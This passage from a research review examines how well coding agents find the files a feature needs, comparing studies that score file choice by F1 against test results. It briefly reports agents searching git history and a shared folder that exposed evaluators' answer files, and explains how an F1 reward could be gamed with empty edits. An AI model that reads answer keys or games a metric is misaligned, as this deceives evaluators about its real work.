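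Larger models scored higher in this study too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.362 without repository access and 0.714 with a Python session. Codex, running GPT-6.1-Terra, reached 0.751 and used only about 110,000 tokens per task. Codex differs from the coordinator in both model and scaffold, and either or both could explain its lead.

An agent can have an F1 around 0.7 and still miss at least one file on most multi-file tasks. Of the 83 tasks with at least two reference files, the coordinator with repository tools found every file in an average of 31.7 (38%), and Codex did so in 29.0 (35%).

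Memorized solutions probably don't explain the small model's results. The coordinator with repository tools scored 0.776 on the 19 Ansible tasks from 2026, which postdate the model's training data, and 0.618 on the Ansible tasks from 2020. This shows that the agent can find files for changes it could not have seen in training. The higher score doesn't show that the agent does better on recent code, because the newer tasks have fewer reference files on average (2.3, compared with 3.5).

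The descriptions of the 38 newer tasks are a weakness because another agent wrote them and could read the developers' changes while doing so. Leaving these tasks out barely changes the coordinator's score, which is 0.689 on the remaining 67.

### Faults in the evaluation itself

Fattha and colleagues list several faults that can create or hide differences between agents. In one, the software that runs the agent accepts an answer before the model has seen the result of any action, so an agent with full access to the repository behaves like a model with none. They fixed this in their Python agent by rejecting any answer in the first turn and stopping each message after one complete action, so that the model had to wait for the output.

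Agents can also copy the developers' change from the repository's later history. To prevent this, the study gave each agent a fresh repository with a single commit and used a guard to block most other ways of finding the change. The guard blocked 159 actions across 141 of 2,205 runs. Of these actions, 69 were Git commands, some of which searched the history for words from the issue.

In some configurations, the guard also allowed access to a shared temporary folder. In four runs, an agent's search of that folder returned the evaluators' files, which listed reference files and earlier answers. Fattha and colleagues discovered this by checking the logs, then fixed the guard and repeated the runs. The effect on the scores was tiny.

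### Does a map of the code help?

In November, Sun and colleagues tested whether a graph of the repository's structure helps agents find files. The 400 tasks came from 100 pull requests in DragonFly and React, each described in four ways. Six models attempted every task under three conditions, for 7,200 runs in total. Each pull request had to change at least one source file, but it did not have to add a feature or change several files.

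In the first condition, the agent received the task description and the directory tree. In the second, it also received results from a graph built by Tree-sitter, an open-source code parser. The graph's nodes are mainly functions and classes, and its edges include calls between functions. For each task, the software looked up matching names in the graph and followed their connections for up to three steps.

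The third condition used ServiceExplorer, a tool that Sun and colleagues developed. It groups a repository's files into modules and the modules into larger packages, and records the dependencies between them. It divides React into 39 packages containing 448 modules. The agent first chooses the relevant packages, then the modules, and finally the files.

These are the average F1 scores across both projects:

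| Model | Unaided | Tree-sitter graph | ServiceExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 0.164 | 0.191 | 0.276 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.336 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.298 | 0.290 | 0.373 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.359 | 0.365 | 0.416 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.285 | 0.313 | 0.406 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.393 | 0.407 | 0.446 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 0.440 on DragonFly unaided, 0.461 with the Tree-sitter graph and 0.511 with ServiceExplorer. On React, the three scores were 0.278, 0.270 and 0.322. The Tree-sitter graph probably did badly on React because it missed most links between files. React's code often passes functions between files indirectly, and the parser recorded only three calls between files in the entire project. Searches then returned functions with common names such as `render` from unrelated packages, which lowered precision from 0.371 to 0.311.

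With ServiceExplorer, Claude Opus 4.6 found more of the right files and named fewer wrong ones. GPT-6.1-Sol's precision rose from 0.345 to 0.520, but its recall fell from 0.533 to 0.462, so it missed more of the files that the developers changed. Although its F1 improved, the result might be worse for a developer who can easily discard a few wrong suggestions.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a graph can make an older model as good as its successor. GPT-5.6-Sol with ServiceExplorer scored 0.406, and GPT-6.1-Sol unaided scored 0.393. The 0.013 difference is small for a study with 100 pull requests and one run per task. The same people built the tool and designed the test, so a replication by another team would be valuable.

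They also argue that small gains matter because errors compound over a long job. If an agent stays on track at each step with probability p, it stays on track for K steps with probability p<sup>K</sup>. Over 20 steps, raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 would raise the probability of success from 12% to 36%. But the study didn't measure this effect, because its agents only named files. The calculation also assumes that an agent never recovers from a mistake, whereas an agent that edits code may learn about a missing file when the program fails to compile.

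ServiceExplorer improved every model's score, but the map of specialists did not help the coordinator. The coordinator may have needed a map less, because it could already search and read the code, whereas an unaided agent in the November study had mainly a directory tree. Running ServiceExplorer with an agent like the coordinator would test this explanation.

### Why the two studies can't be ranked against each other

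It would be easy to read Codex's 0.751 and GPT-6.1-Sol's 0.393 as evidence that one agent is nearly twice as good as the other. The studies differ too much for that:

| | Fattha and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Three, in Python | One in C++, one in JavaScript and TypeScript |
| Size of change | At least two reference files in 83 of 105 tasks | At least one source file |
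| Description | Issue text, sometimes with names from the code | Four levels of detail, without file names, paths or new symbols |
| Access to the code | Agents search and read it | Directory tree, with or without a graph |
| Main score | Pooled F1 | Average F1 per task |

The studies have no model in common, so no result shows how scores on one scale correspond to scores on the other. Even when the same model is tested on the same two projects, its scores can differ greatly from one test to another, as Claude Opus 4.6's did between November and the March study by Sun and colleagues.

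Comparisons within each study are much safer, because the agents worked on the same tasks under the same scoring rules. As a rough summary, agents free to explore three Python projects scored about 0.6 to 0.75, and agents with less access and stricter descriptions scored about 0.16 to 0.45. Newer models have since appeared, so none of these figures is an upper limit.

### Results for features alone

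Two benchmarks contain only feature tasks but use scores other than F1. Jiang and colleagues had agents edit the code in Doc2Feat-Bench and reported a file matched rate, which measures how well the edited files agree with the reference files. Claude Sonnet 4 in the OpenHands scaffold had the highest rate, 67.5%, on the 114 tasks that annotators had checked. Just under half of these tasks involve changes to more than one file.

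This rate isn't F1, and the models date from 2025. The rate also depends heavily on the scaffold. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 48% in Agentless and 0% in OpenHands, where it failed to write tool calls in the correct format, so it couldn't open or change the files. A low file score can therefore result from failed tool calls rather than a poor search.

*FeatX* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses 38 commits that edit features in five Java projects. The commits change an average of 4.5 files, which makes this the closest match to a benchmark of multi-file features. But the score is F1 over functions, so an agent that chooses the right file but the wrong function gets no credit. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.270. About half of the functions it named were right (precision 0.507), but it missed more than four fifths of those the developers changed (recall 0.184).

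FeatX, the researchers' own tool, scored 0.385. It first lists the program's existing features and links each one to its code, so the agent starts from the code behind the feature the user wants to change. The result is promising, but the researchers decided by hand whether each newly created function was correct. This avoids penalizing an agent for choosing a different name for a function, but it also means that the tool's developers judged part of its score.

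### New files and documentation

Average scores don't show which kinds of files agents miss. Fattha and colleagues counted new files separately and found that agents almost never predict them. The developers created 10 new source files across the 105 tasks, and the best agents named 3 of them by exact path. The developers also created 175 other files, mostly tests and changelog entries, and the best agent named 2% of these.

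Agents proposed new tests and changelog entries because their instructions asked for tests and documentation, but they rarely guessed the file names the developers had chosen. The main score excludes tests and changelogs, so these misses hardly affect the figures above. Counting every file in the pull requests would give 727 reference files, 185 of them new. An agent that named every existing file and nothing else would then have a recall of 0.75.

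Documentation was easy to find in one project and hard in another. The table shows the share of reference files that three agents found:

| Agent | Ansible 2020, code | Ansible 2020, documentation | qutebrowser, code | qutebrowser, documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator with repository tools | 71% | 29% | 82% | 85% |
| Coordinator with specialists | 71% | 12% | 83% | 61% |
| Codex | 73% | 23% | 69% | 91% |

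The two projects document their changes differently. In qutebrowser, 9 of the 11 documentation changes are to the generated settings page, so an agent that finds the page's source file has a good clue that the page will change too. Ansible's 16 changes are spread over 15 prose files, such as user guides and upgrade advice. The issues don't mention them, and nothing in the code points to a particular guide. With so few documentation files, the percentages are rough, but the contrast between the projects appears for all three agents.

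Stronger models may still have trouble with these supporting files. In *Skill Dreaming*, Song, Turner and colleagues (2026) measured F1 over kinds of change, such as code, tests, documentation and changelogs, instead of individual files. A basic agent with Claude Opus 5 resolved 83% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks they tested but scored only 0.62 on this measure. Giving it lessons extracted from the project's earlier pull requests raised the score to 0.74. The measure also penalizes unnecessary kinds of change, so omissions alone don't explain the low score. Most of these tasks are bug fixes, and a benchmark of features could give a different result.

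### Why these misses cost more on features

Adding a feature is more likely to require a new file than fixing a bug, which usually means repairing existing code. In Doc2Feat-Bench, 13.56% of tasks require a new file, compared with 1.70% in SWE-bench.

Suppose a feature requires changes to two existing files and one new file. An agent that names only the existing files gets an F1 of 0.80. If it also proposes a new file under a different name, its F1 falls to 0.67. Naming only the two existing files would score 1.00 on a bug fix that changes just those files.

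If every task with a new file looked like this one, wrongly named files would lower average F1 by about 0.045 on Doc2Feat-Bench and 0.006 on SWE-bench. The first figure is close to the 0.044 that Claude Opus 4.6 gained from ServiceExplorer on React. A benchmark that mixes features with bug fixes understates this loss for features. In the main reference sets of Fattha and colleagues, only 3% of the files are new.

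When agents build a feature into existing code, they can also miss files they should have created. Jiang and colleagues examined 160 failed attempts and found that in 39% of them the agent had tried to add the feature by modifying the code of an existing one. Some of the new code may have belonged in those files anyway, so the figure doesn't show how often this lowers F1.

Documentation follows a similar pattern. A bug fix often makes the program behave as the manual already describes, so the manual doesn't need to change, but a new feature leaves the manual incomplete until somebody adds it. At least 48% of the feature pull requests that Jiang and colleagues collected changed documentation, although some of those changes were only changelog entries. If the documentation is ordinary prose like Ansible's, an agent could find all the code for a feature and still miss the page that documents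 it.

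## Whether a correct feature must change the same files

File-level F1 is a fair score only if every working version of the feature must change exactly the files that the merged pull request changed. But programmers can build the same feature in different files, pull requests often contain unrelated edits, and reviewers ask for extra changes before merging.

### One feature, two designs

Suppose users of the expense program want to see report totals in another currency. The program already has a file, `money.py`, that rounds and formats amounts. One developer adds the conversion functions there, calls them from `report.py` and adds an option to `cli.py`. Another puts the same functions in a new helper module, `currency.py`, and makes the same changes to `report.py` and `cli.py`. Both versions give users correct totals, but their scores depend on which one the maintainers merged:

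| Agent file set | F1 if the maintainers extended `money.py` | F1 if they added `currency.py` |
|---|---|---|
| `money.py`, `report.py`, `cli.py` | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| `currency.py`, `report.py`, `cli.py` | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| `money.py`, `report.py` (option missing) | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The agent in the last row left out the option, so users can't ask for a conversion. If the maintainers extended `money.py`, this unfinished feature still scores higher than the finished one with the helper module. Removing new files from both sets would only raise the two 0.67 scores to 0.80.

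Correct solutions to the same task often differ. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) compared correct patches from four models with the reference patches on tasks from SWE-bench and a newer benchmark, SWE-bench-Live. In 77% of the cases there were at least two different solutions, and in 11% the four models and the developers each produced a different one. Two patches can count as different even if they edit the same file, so the sets of modified files must differ less often. The tasks also include many bug fixes, and feature requests usually leave more design decisions open, so file sets probably vary more for features.

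Some researchers limit what they conclude from file comparisons for this reason. *ORCA* (2026) tests repairs of failures in systems of many small services. It reports whether a patch touches a file from the developers' fix, but only as a measure of localization, because a patch can stop the same failure from a different file. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) calls its use of the reference patch a "projection" and acknowledges that valid fixes in other places get low recall.

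### Fixes that passed without the reference files

The best-known evidence is from January 2025, before current agents, and mostly concerns bug fixes. In *Do SWE-Agents Solve Multi-File Issues Like Humans?*, Ganhotra (2025) examined the 71 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose reference patches change several files. The ten highest-ranked systems at the time had together resolved 29 of these tasks, and in 20 of them at least one system had passed the tests with a patch to a single file.

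In two of the 20 tasks, the successful patches touched none of the reference files. One was in the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where the developers changed `sklearn/base.py` and `sklearn/feature_selection/_base.py`. Four systems passed the tests by changing `sklearn/utils/_set_output.py` instead, so each would have an F1 of 0. In a task from the web framework Django, the developers changed `utils.py` and `views.py` in the same folder. All ten systems passed by changing `utils.py` but not `views.py`, so each would have an F1 of 0.67 if leftover scripts were ignored.

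The tests may, however, have accepted incomplete patches. In another Django task that all ten systems resolved, the developers edited the file of schema code that all supported databases share. Eight systems edited that file too, but the other two edited only the version for SQLite, one of those databases. Their patches may leave the problem in place for every other database, and tests that run only on SQLite would miss it. Ganhotra notes that some of the agents' patches might be better than the developers', but that an expert on each project would have to review them. Without such a review, the 20 tasks show that a patch can pass the tests without changing all the reference files, but not that a correct fix can leave some of them unchanged.

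*MemRepair* (2026) found the same kind of mismatch in repairs of security vulnerabilities. Its system resolved 116 of 200 tasks, and 30 of the 116 accepted patches left out at least one reference file. A manual analysis identified two common patterns:

- The developers corrected a low-level function, while the agent blocked the bad input in the code that calls it.
- The developers' patch included files that did not affect the program's behavior, such as header definitions, and the agent left them alone.

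Both patterns lower recall, but only the first may reflect a flaw in the agent's work. Correcting the function protects all the code that calls it, whereas a check in one place may protect only that code path, so a low file score in the first pattern could point to a repair that is too narrow.

### Unrelated edits in the reference patch

Researchers call a commit tangled if it combines changes made for different purposes, such as a bug fix and unrelated cleanup. In the classic study, *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* (2013), Herzig and Zeller inspected more than 7,000 commits linked to issues in five Java projects. They labeled a commit as tangled or single-purpose only when they had no doubt.

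Depending on the project, between 7% and 20% of bug fixes were tangled. These figures are lower bounds, because Herzig and Zeller couldn't classify 2,498 of the 3,047 bug fixes. Of the 549 they could classify, 298 were tangled. When they automatically separated the changes in the tangled commits and recounted the bugs linked to each file, the count changed for 16.6% of source files on average.

Herzig and Zeller don't think developers should stop tangling changes. If a misleading method name caused a bug, they argue, renaming the method is part of the fix. But the renaming may require changes to every file that calls the method, and an agent that fixes the bug without renaming anything would miss those files.

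The number of files unrelated to the request matters more for a file score than the number of tangled commits. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020), in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, had four people label every changed line in the fixes for 2,328 bugs in Java projects. They estimate that 7% to 21% of the changes to production files (those that are part of the program itself) had no line that contributed to the fix. For all Java files, the range was 39% to 48%, mainly because of tests. The estimates are ranges because the labelers disagreed on some lines.

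These estimates imply a limit on pooled F1. If a share t of the reference files is unnecessary, an agent that changes exactly the necessary files has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1 − t, so

F1 = 2(1 − t) / (2 − t)

With t between 7% and 21%, this perfectly focused agent would score between 0.88 and 0.96. If test files counted too, it would score between 0.68 and 0.76. The rates come from bug fixes in Java, so the limit for features could be higher or lower.

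A pull request can also contain more work than a single commit. In the projects *The Ground Is Shifting* (2026) examined, merged pull requests contained 2 to 7 commits on average, and 35% to 65% had more than one. Many projects squash a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, which removes boundaries that could have helped an evaluator separate the changes.

Altunhan, Kamalı and Tüzün (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Classify Pull Request-Issue Alignments*, describe an earlier study of 194 pull requests from the Transformers machine-learning library. Of these, 13.4% contained changes unrelated to their issue, 16.5% did not fully address it, and another 2% had both problems. Among the 163 that maintainers merged, 75% matched their issue exactly. If an evaluator used the other quarter as reference patches, those patches would do too much, too little or both.

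Human screening doesn't remove this problem. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) examined all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found 68 in which the pull request and the issue did not match. In 22, the pull request went beyond the issue. One of these, from the documentation tool Sphinx, closed three issues, although the task describes only one. In 16 tasks, the developers' solution was incomplete and needed a later pull request. An agent that made the whole change at once could lose precision for editing a file that the developers had overlooked.

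Discussion also adds work. In six of the tasks, the pull request addressed a new problem that somebody raised after the issue was posted. Reviewers can add work too, for example by accepting the currency option only after the developer also changes `settings.py` so that the program remembers the user's choice. An agent that sees only the original request has no reason to make that change.

*An Empirical Study on the Amount of Changes Required for Merge Request* (2025) separates the initial size of a merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request) from the changes made before acceptance. Applying the same split to file lists would show which files were added during review, but not which of them were optional, since a reviewer may have noticed a file that the feature needed all along.

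### When the agent's patch is larger or smaller

Patches that pass the tests also differ from the reference in size. Shayanfar and colleagues compared their sizes on the 1,083 tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved. Its patches were typically larger than the reference on FeatBench and smaller on FeatureBench, whether measured in files, lines or functions. On FEA-Bench and the two collections of bug fixes, the typical patch was about the same size as the reference.

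FeatBench gives the agent no interface hints, so it may have more freedom in how it builds the feature. FeatureBench's reference patches contain many comments and docstrings that the tests don't need, but these can't fully explain why the agent also changed fewer files and functions. The agent may have found more compact designs, or the tests may have accepted incomplete features.

A difference in size alone limits F1. If the agent changes a files and the developers changed r, then

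F1 ≤ 2 × min(a, r) / (a + r)

An agent that changes twice as many files as the developers can score an F1 of at most 0.67, even if it includes every reference file. For the Qwen models in the study, roughly 60% to 70% of resolved runs changed more than twice as many files as the reference patch. Those runs would score below 0.67 unless the evaluator filtered out some of the extra files. Claude Opus 4.6 changed about the same number of files as the developers in 54% of its resolved runs, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 17%. Each model resolved a different set of tasks, so these figures don't show that a stronger model would write a smaller patch for the same task.

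Some extra files are left over from testing. In one of the Sphinx tasks that Ganhotra lists, 29 of the 31 files in a successful patch were a test script and a test project with its generated web pages. The patch's F1 would be 0.06 with those files and 0.50 without them.

Other extra files come from work that nobody requested. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents also tangle their changes, for example by refactoring existing code while adding a feature. It cites a study in which agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified were twice as large as the developers'. Low precision is a fair criticism in these cases, because somebody has to review the extra edits.

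### Why maintainers might prefer the same files

The two currency designs are equally useful to users, but the maintainers may strongly prefer one. If `money.py` holds all the code that handles amounts, a separate module splits up related code, and a developer who later changes how the program rounds may overlook one part. Ganhotra similarly argues that many of the one-file patches would probably need significant changes before maintainers accepted them. The merged patch records where the maintainers agreed to put the code.

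Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Commit*, argue that maintainers often reject working code from agents because it ignores the project's conventions or duplicates functions that already exist. They tested whether an agent could learn those conventions from the project's history. For each of 24 past commits, the agent did the following:

1. It attempted the change from a description, without seeing the developers' version.
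2. It compared its attempt with the developers' patch, including which files each had changed.
3. It added lessons from the comparison to a document, or revised earlier ones.

Claude Opus 4.6 then attempted seven later changes with and without this document. One measure was file IoU (intersection over union, or Jaccard overlap) between the files the agent edited and those the developers had changed. The agent had learned from the commits either one after another or in parallel, and the lessons came either from all 24 commits or only from those in the same category as the new task.

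| How the agent learned | File IoU with lessons | File IoU without lessons |
|---|---|---|
| One after another, all commits | 80% | 61% |
| In parallel, same category | 80% | 68% |
| In parallel, all commits | 81% | 72% |
| One after another, same category | 71% | 71% |

In the first setting, the lessons also brought the agent's patches closer in length to the developers'. The agent's patches were on average 159% longer than the developers' without lessons and 69% longer with them.

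The improvement in overlap is less certain than it looks in the first row. An agent without lessons can't be affected by how the other agent learned, yet its overlap varied from 61% to 72% across the four settings, so chance differences between runs could account for much of a gain of 9 or 12 points. With only seven tasks, one result can also change the average substantially. On a bug in code that shares a random number generator, the agent with lessons edited exactly the files the developers did, while the one without lessons edited an unrelated module. That task alone would add 14 points to the difference in its setting.

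Two language models also judged the patches in pairs. In the second setting, where the lessons raised overlap from 68% to 80%, the models rated the agent without lessons better at choosing files and functions in 41% of comparisons and the agent with lessons better in 25%, with ties in the rest. The study used a single internal repository, had no maintainers rate the patches, and did not report whether the patches passed tests. It provides some evidence that agents can learn from a project's history where its developers tend to put changes, which would be impossible if the developers' choices were arbitrary. But it doesn't show that maintainers would rather merge patches with higher overlap.

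The merged patch has a similar limitation, because it shows one set of files that the maintainers accepted but not which other sets they would have rejected. If they would have merged a patch with `currency.py` just as readily, the agent that created that file unfairly loses a third of its score.

### Allowing for other correct solutions

One remedy is to accept several file sets for each task, compute F1 against each and keep the highest score. Both currency designs would then score 1.00, and the version without the option would score 0.80. An agent that put the conversion functions in both `money.py` and `currency.py` would score 0.86, so duplication would still lower its score.

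Research on program repair has long allowed more than one correct answer. *MultiMend* (2025) accepts a patch if it is identical to the developer's, if it matches a patch from an earlier system that the community has reviewed, or if it does the same thing with different code. Evaluators could similarly collect additional file sets from agents' patches that pass the tests. People would have to review these patches first so that an incomplete one doesn't become a reference answer. Each added set can only raise scores, so results from before and after it is added are not comparable. The added sets would also favor agents similar to those that produced them.

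An evaluator could also divide the reference files into required and optional ones, and remove the optional ones from both the reference set and the agent's set before computing F1. *ArkEval* (2026), a benchmark of repairs to programs in the language ArkTS, does something similar by comparing agents' answers with a curated list of relevant files from the developers' patch. RucTangle, a tool by Jiang, Kim and colleagues for separating tangled changes, could help prepare such a list. It uses an agent to group the changes in a patch by purpose, then checks that the code still runs after each group is applied. They tested it on patches written by agents, so an evaluator would need to check its groupings on developers' pull requests.

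Running tests can't fully determine which files a feature requires. RACE-Bench's method, which removes the changes to one file at a time and reruns the tests, would label `currency.py` as necessary because the rest of that patch calls it, even though a different design could implement the feature without that file.

A stricter approach is to require only the files that every known solution changes. For the currency feature, these are `report.py` and `cli.py`, while `money.py` and `currency.py` become optional. Both complete designs then score 1.00, correctly ranking above the design without the option, which scores 0.67. But the evaluator can no longer tell whether the agent put the conversion code in a sensible place.

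Requiring only the files that every accepted solution changes can also leave little to measure. In each of the 20 tasks from Ganhotra's analysis, one accepted patch changes a single file, so the solutions can share at most one file. According to the file lists, 13 tasks have one reference file that every successful system changed, and the other seven have none. The evaluator would have to drop those seven, and the remaining 13 would no longer test changes to several files. If some of the one-file patches were incomplete, this method would also discard files that a correct fix needs.

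An evaluator who can't collect other solutions could put less weight on extra files. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026), which tests how well search tools find files for agents to read, reports the share of material from outside the reference set only as a diagnostic, because some of it may be useful even though nobody has judged it. For edited files, an evaluator could likewise use recall as the main score and list the extra files separately for inspection.

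Even with these remedies, it is unclear how high a good agent should score. Evaluators could find out by asking a second experienced developer on each project to build a sample of the features without seeing the merged versions. The average F1 between the two developers' file sets would be a more realistic target than 1.00. If it were 0.80, an agent that scored 0.78 would choose the same files as the maintainers about as often as one of their colleagues does.

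## Whether changing the right files means the feature works

An agent can implement a working feature by changing different files from the ones the developers changed, so a low F1 score doesn't prove that the agent failed. A high score could still be good evidence of success if agents that find the right files usually write the right code in them.

### A perfect score for a useless patch

For the export command, an agent could add a blank line to `cli.py`, `storage.py` and `docs/commands.md` and create `commands/export.py` with only a comment in it. Its F1 would be 1.00, but the program would behave as before. If the agent emptied the three existing files instead, it would get the same score and break the program.

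For any task, an evaluator can take a patch that implements the feature, replace every edit with a blank line, and get a useless patch with the same F1. Any F1 threshold that accepts the working patch would also accept the useless one. Ignoring whitespace changes doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can add a comment or an unused variable instead. To tell the two patches apart, the evaluator would have to examine what the edits do, but this metric compares only file paths.

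An agent has no incentive to write such a patch unless it is trained on F1. If F1 were the training reward, a model would get the full reward for changing the right files, and writing the feature, which is much harder, would not increase it. Training would also encourage the guessing that F1 rewards when agents only name files, since adding a blank line to a file takes little more effort than naming it. The text-similarity reward in *SWE-RL* is harder to exploit this way because it compares the contents of the patches.

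Choosing prompts by F1 can have a milder version of the same effect. A team that tries many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one may end up with a prompt that makes the agent edit the manual and the settings file more often without improving its code.

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LoCoBench-Agent*, found a related problem while designing scores for coding agents on 8,000 tasks. When they compared possible metrics with the number of files each agent modified, many rewarded agents for modifying more files whether or not the task required it. This could have distorted the rankings considerably, since the tested models modified between about 8,600 and 35,000 files in total on the same tasks. After they switched to ratios and per-file averages, the correlation between files modified and their main comprehension score was only 0.23.

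File-level F1 has some protection against this bias because modifying unneeded files lowers precision. But a metric without the bias may still not measure whether the code works. Execution success rate, one of the nine metrics that Qiu and colleagues kept, depends on how many different tools the agent used and how many of its tool calls ran without errors, so an agent could score well with code that fails every test.

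### Giving an agent the right files

If finding the right files were the main obstacle, an agent given the list in advance should succeed far more often. Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Agentic AI Ready for Real-World Hardware Engineering?* using Phoenix-bench, a set of 511 tasks from 114 hardware projects. The tasks are repairs to code that describes circuits, not new features, and the median reference patch changes three files. An agent resolves a task if its patch passes the project's simulation tests.

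Zou and colleagues gave each agent the list of files in the reference patch and changed nothing else. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, resolved 38.6% of the tasks without the list and 39.9% with it. Two other agents, Codex and OpenHands, improved by almost exactly the same amount. For Claude Code, the small gain was the net result of large changes in both directions:

| | Resolved with the list | Failed with the list |
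|---|---|---|
| Resolved without the list | 84 | 113 |
| Failed without the list | 120 | 194 |

Zou and colleagues suggest four reasons why the 113 lost successes nearly canceled the 120 gains:

- A file name doesn't tell the agent which line to change or how, so it often makes the wrong edit in the right file.
- The agent may treat the list as an instruction to edit something, and break code that it would otherwise have left alone.
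- A plain list doesn't show how changes pass from one part of the circuit to another, so the agent may fix one file and neglect others connected to it.
- The list can't tell the agent that a file already behaves correctly. Zou and colleagues suggest checking whether the code passes before editing it.

The paper's HPDcache example illustrates the point about connections. In this cache design, a new configuration signal has to pass through three modules in three files, and the agent must connect the modules at each level. Knowing the file names doesn't tell the agent how to do that. The suggested check before editing is less convincing, because an unchanged repository fails all 511 tasks, so the check would never stop the agent from editing.

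Chance may also explain many of the changes. With the list, Claude Code resolved 43% of the tasks it had resolved without it and 38% of those it had failed, so success in one condition hardly predicted success in the other. That could happen if its results vary a lot between attempts. The study ran each condition only once, so it has no second run without the list to compare with. Variation between attempts can be large. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) ran agents three times on each of 284 other software tasks, and GPT-5.4 in Codex passed 43.5% of the individual attempts but only 29.2% of the tasks on all three.

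A rough 95% interval for the list's effect on Claude Code runs from −4.5 to +7.2 percentage points, so the true effect may be larger than the measured average. But missing files clearly weren't the only problem. Without the list, Claude Code missed at least one of the reference hardware files in 77% of its 314 failures. If missing files had been the only cause of those failures, the list would have raised its resolved rate to about 86%. In the other 23%, it edited all of those files but still got the repair wrong.

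Information about the fault itself helped far more. Claude Code resolved 84.0% of the tasks when it could read the simulator's error log and revise its patch once. The log is a lot of help because it comes from the same checks that score the patch, and it can show the faulty line and the expected values. With the log, Claude Code fixed 74% of the failures in which it had edited only some of the reference files, and 69% of those in which it had edited all of them.

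In *Scrouting*, NS, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, the scout, to explore a repository and write a note for a stronger model that does the coding. The note lists likely files and may include a test that reproduces the problem. They trained the scout only on searches that had found the right files. This is a sensible use of file matching, because the scout doesn't have to write the feature or the fix.

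The test used 266 Python tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, including both features and bug fixes. The scout's average recall was 0.575 on the 159 tasks that the system solved and 0.552 on the 107 that it didn't, so recall had almost no relation to the outcome. These figures don't show whether the files in the final patch predict success, because the stronger model, Kimi K2.5, can search the repository itself and correct a poor list from the scout. On 263 of the tasks, Kimi K2.5 solved 60.1% with the notes and 56.3% without them, a difference that could easily be chance.

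### Choosing between agents by file score

RACE-Bench provides the most direct evidence on features, because Liu and colleagues measured both file choice and test results on the same 528 feature additions. They ran three open-source agents, all using DeepSeek V3.2, and gave each one the feature request and the new tests. Recall covers only the files that must change for the tests to pass.

The table compares their results with those of three agents on Phoenix-bench, all running GPT-5.2. Neither study reports F1, so the table gives the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall.

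| Benchmark | Agent | Precision | Recall | Approximate F1 | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Bench | mini-SWE-Agent | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 70% |
| RACE-Bench | AutoCodeRover | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 29% |
| RACE-Bench | TraeAgent | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 53% |
| Phoenix-bench | OpenHands | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 34% |
| Phoenix-bench | SWE-agent | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 28% |
| Phoenix-bench | Agentless | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 19% |

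AutoCodeRover's file scores are close to mini-SWE-Agent's, but it resolved fewer than half as many features. TraeAgent chose files much less precisely than AutoCodeRover but resolved nearly twice as many features. With all four models that Zou and colleagues tried on Phoenix-bench, SWE-agent had a higher F1 than OpenHands but resolved fewer tasks. A team that used F1 to choose between AutoCodeRover and TraeAgent, or between SWE-agent and OpenHands, would have picked the agent that resolved fewer tasks.

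On Phoenix-bench, recall alone tracks resolved rate better than F1 does. All eight open-source agents that ran with GPT-5.2 rank in the same order by recall as by resolved rate, except that the last two swap places. Part of this agreement is automatic, since an agent that edits nothing has a recall of zero and also fails the task. On RACE-Bench, however, recall would still rank AutoCodeRover above TraeAgent.

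AutoCodeRover's failures show that file F1 can be high even when the feature doesn't work. It produced 356 patches that applied cleanly but failed at least one test. On average, these patches changed 81% of the necessary files, and only 8% of the files they changed were irrelevant, for an F1 of about 0.86. Its 152 successful patches scored higher, at 0.96, but an evaluator who saw only a score of 0.86 would be unlikely to guess that the patches had failed.

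RACE-Bench's file lists can differ from the sets of files that agents edited. A language model first summarizes the agent's reasoning, including which files the agent considered relevant, and the evaluation then adds information from the patch if the patch applies. TraeAgent's precision may therefore be low partly because its lists include files that it considered but never changed.

Few other feature benchmarks publish enough data to compare file scores with test results. Jiang and colleagues reported how well the files agents changed matched those in the reference on Doc2Feat-Bench, previously called NoCode-bench, but later work with the benchmark doesn't always include this measure. *Architecture-Aware Multi-Design Generation for Repository-Level Feature Addition* (2026), for example, evaluates its system on NoCode-bench by the share of features successfully added, the share of patches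 that pass all the older tests, and the share of new tests passed.

### What a missing file suggests

Missing a reference file is stronger evidence that a patch fails than editing every reference file is that it works. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, examined patches by three agents on two versions of SWE-bench and recorded whether each patch edited every reference file. They ignored extra files, so this measures recall rather than F1. On SWE-bench Verified, 33% to 41% of each agent's failed patches missed at least one reference file, compared with 4% to 8% of its successful ones.

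Most of the failed patches had therefore edited all the right files. Adding up the published counts for the three agents shows how often a patch passed the tests, depending on whether it included every reference file:

| Benchmark | Reference files edited | Patches | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | All | 1,084 | 68% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Not all | 255 | 20% |
| SWE-bench Lite | All | 740 | 48% |
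| SWE-bench Lite | Not all | 131 | 13% |

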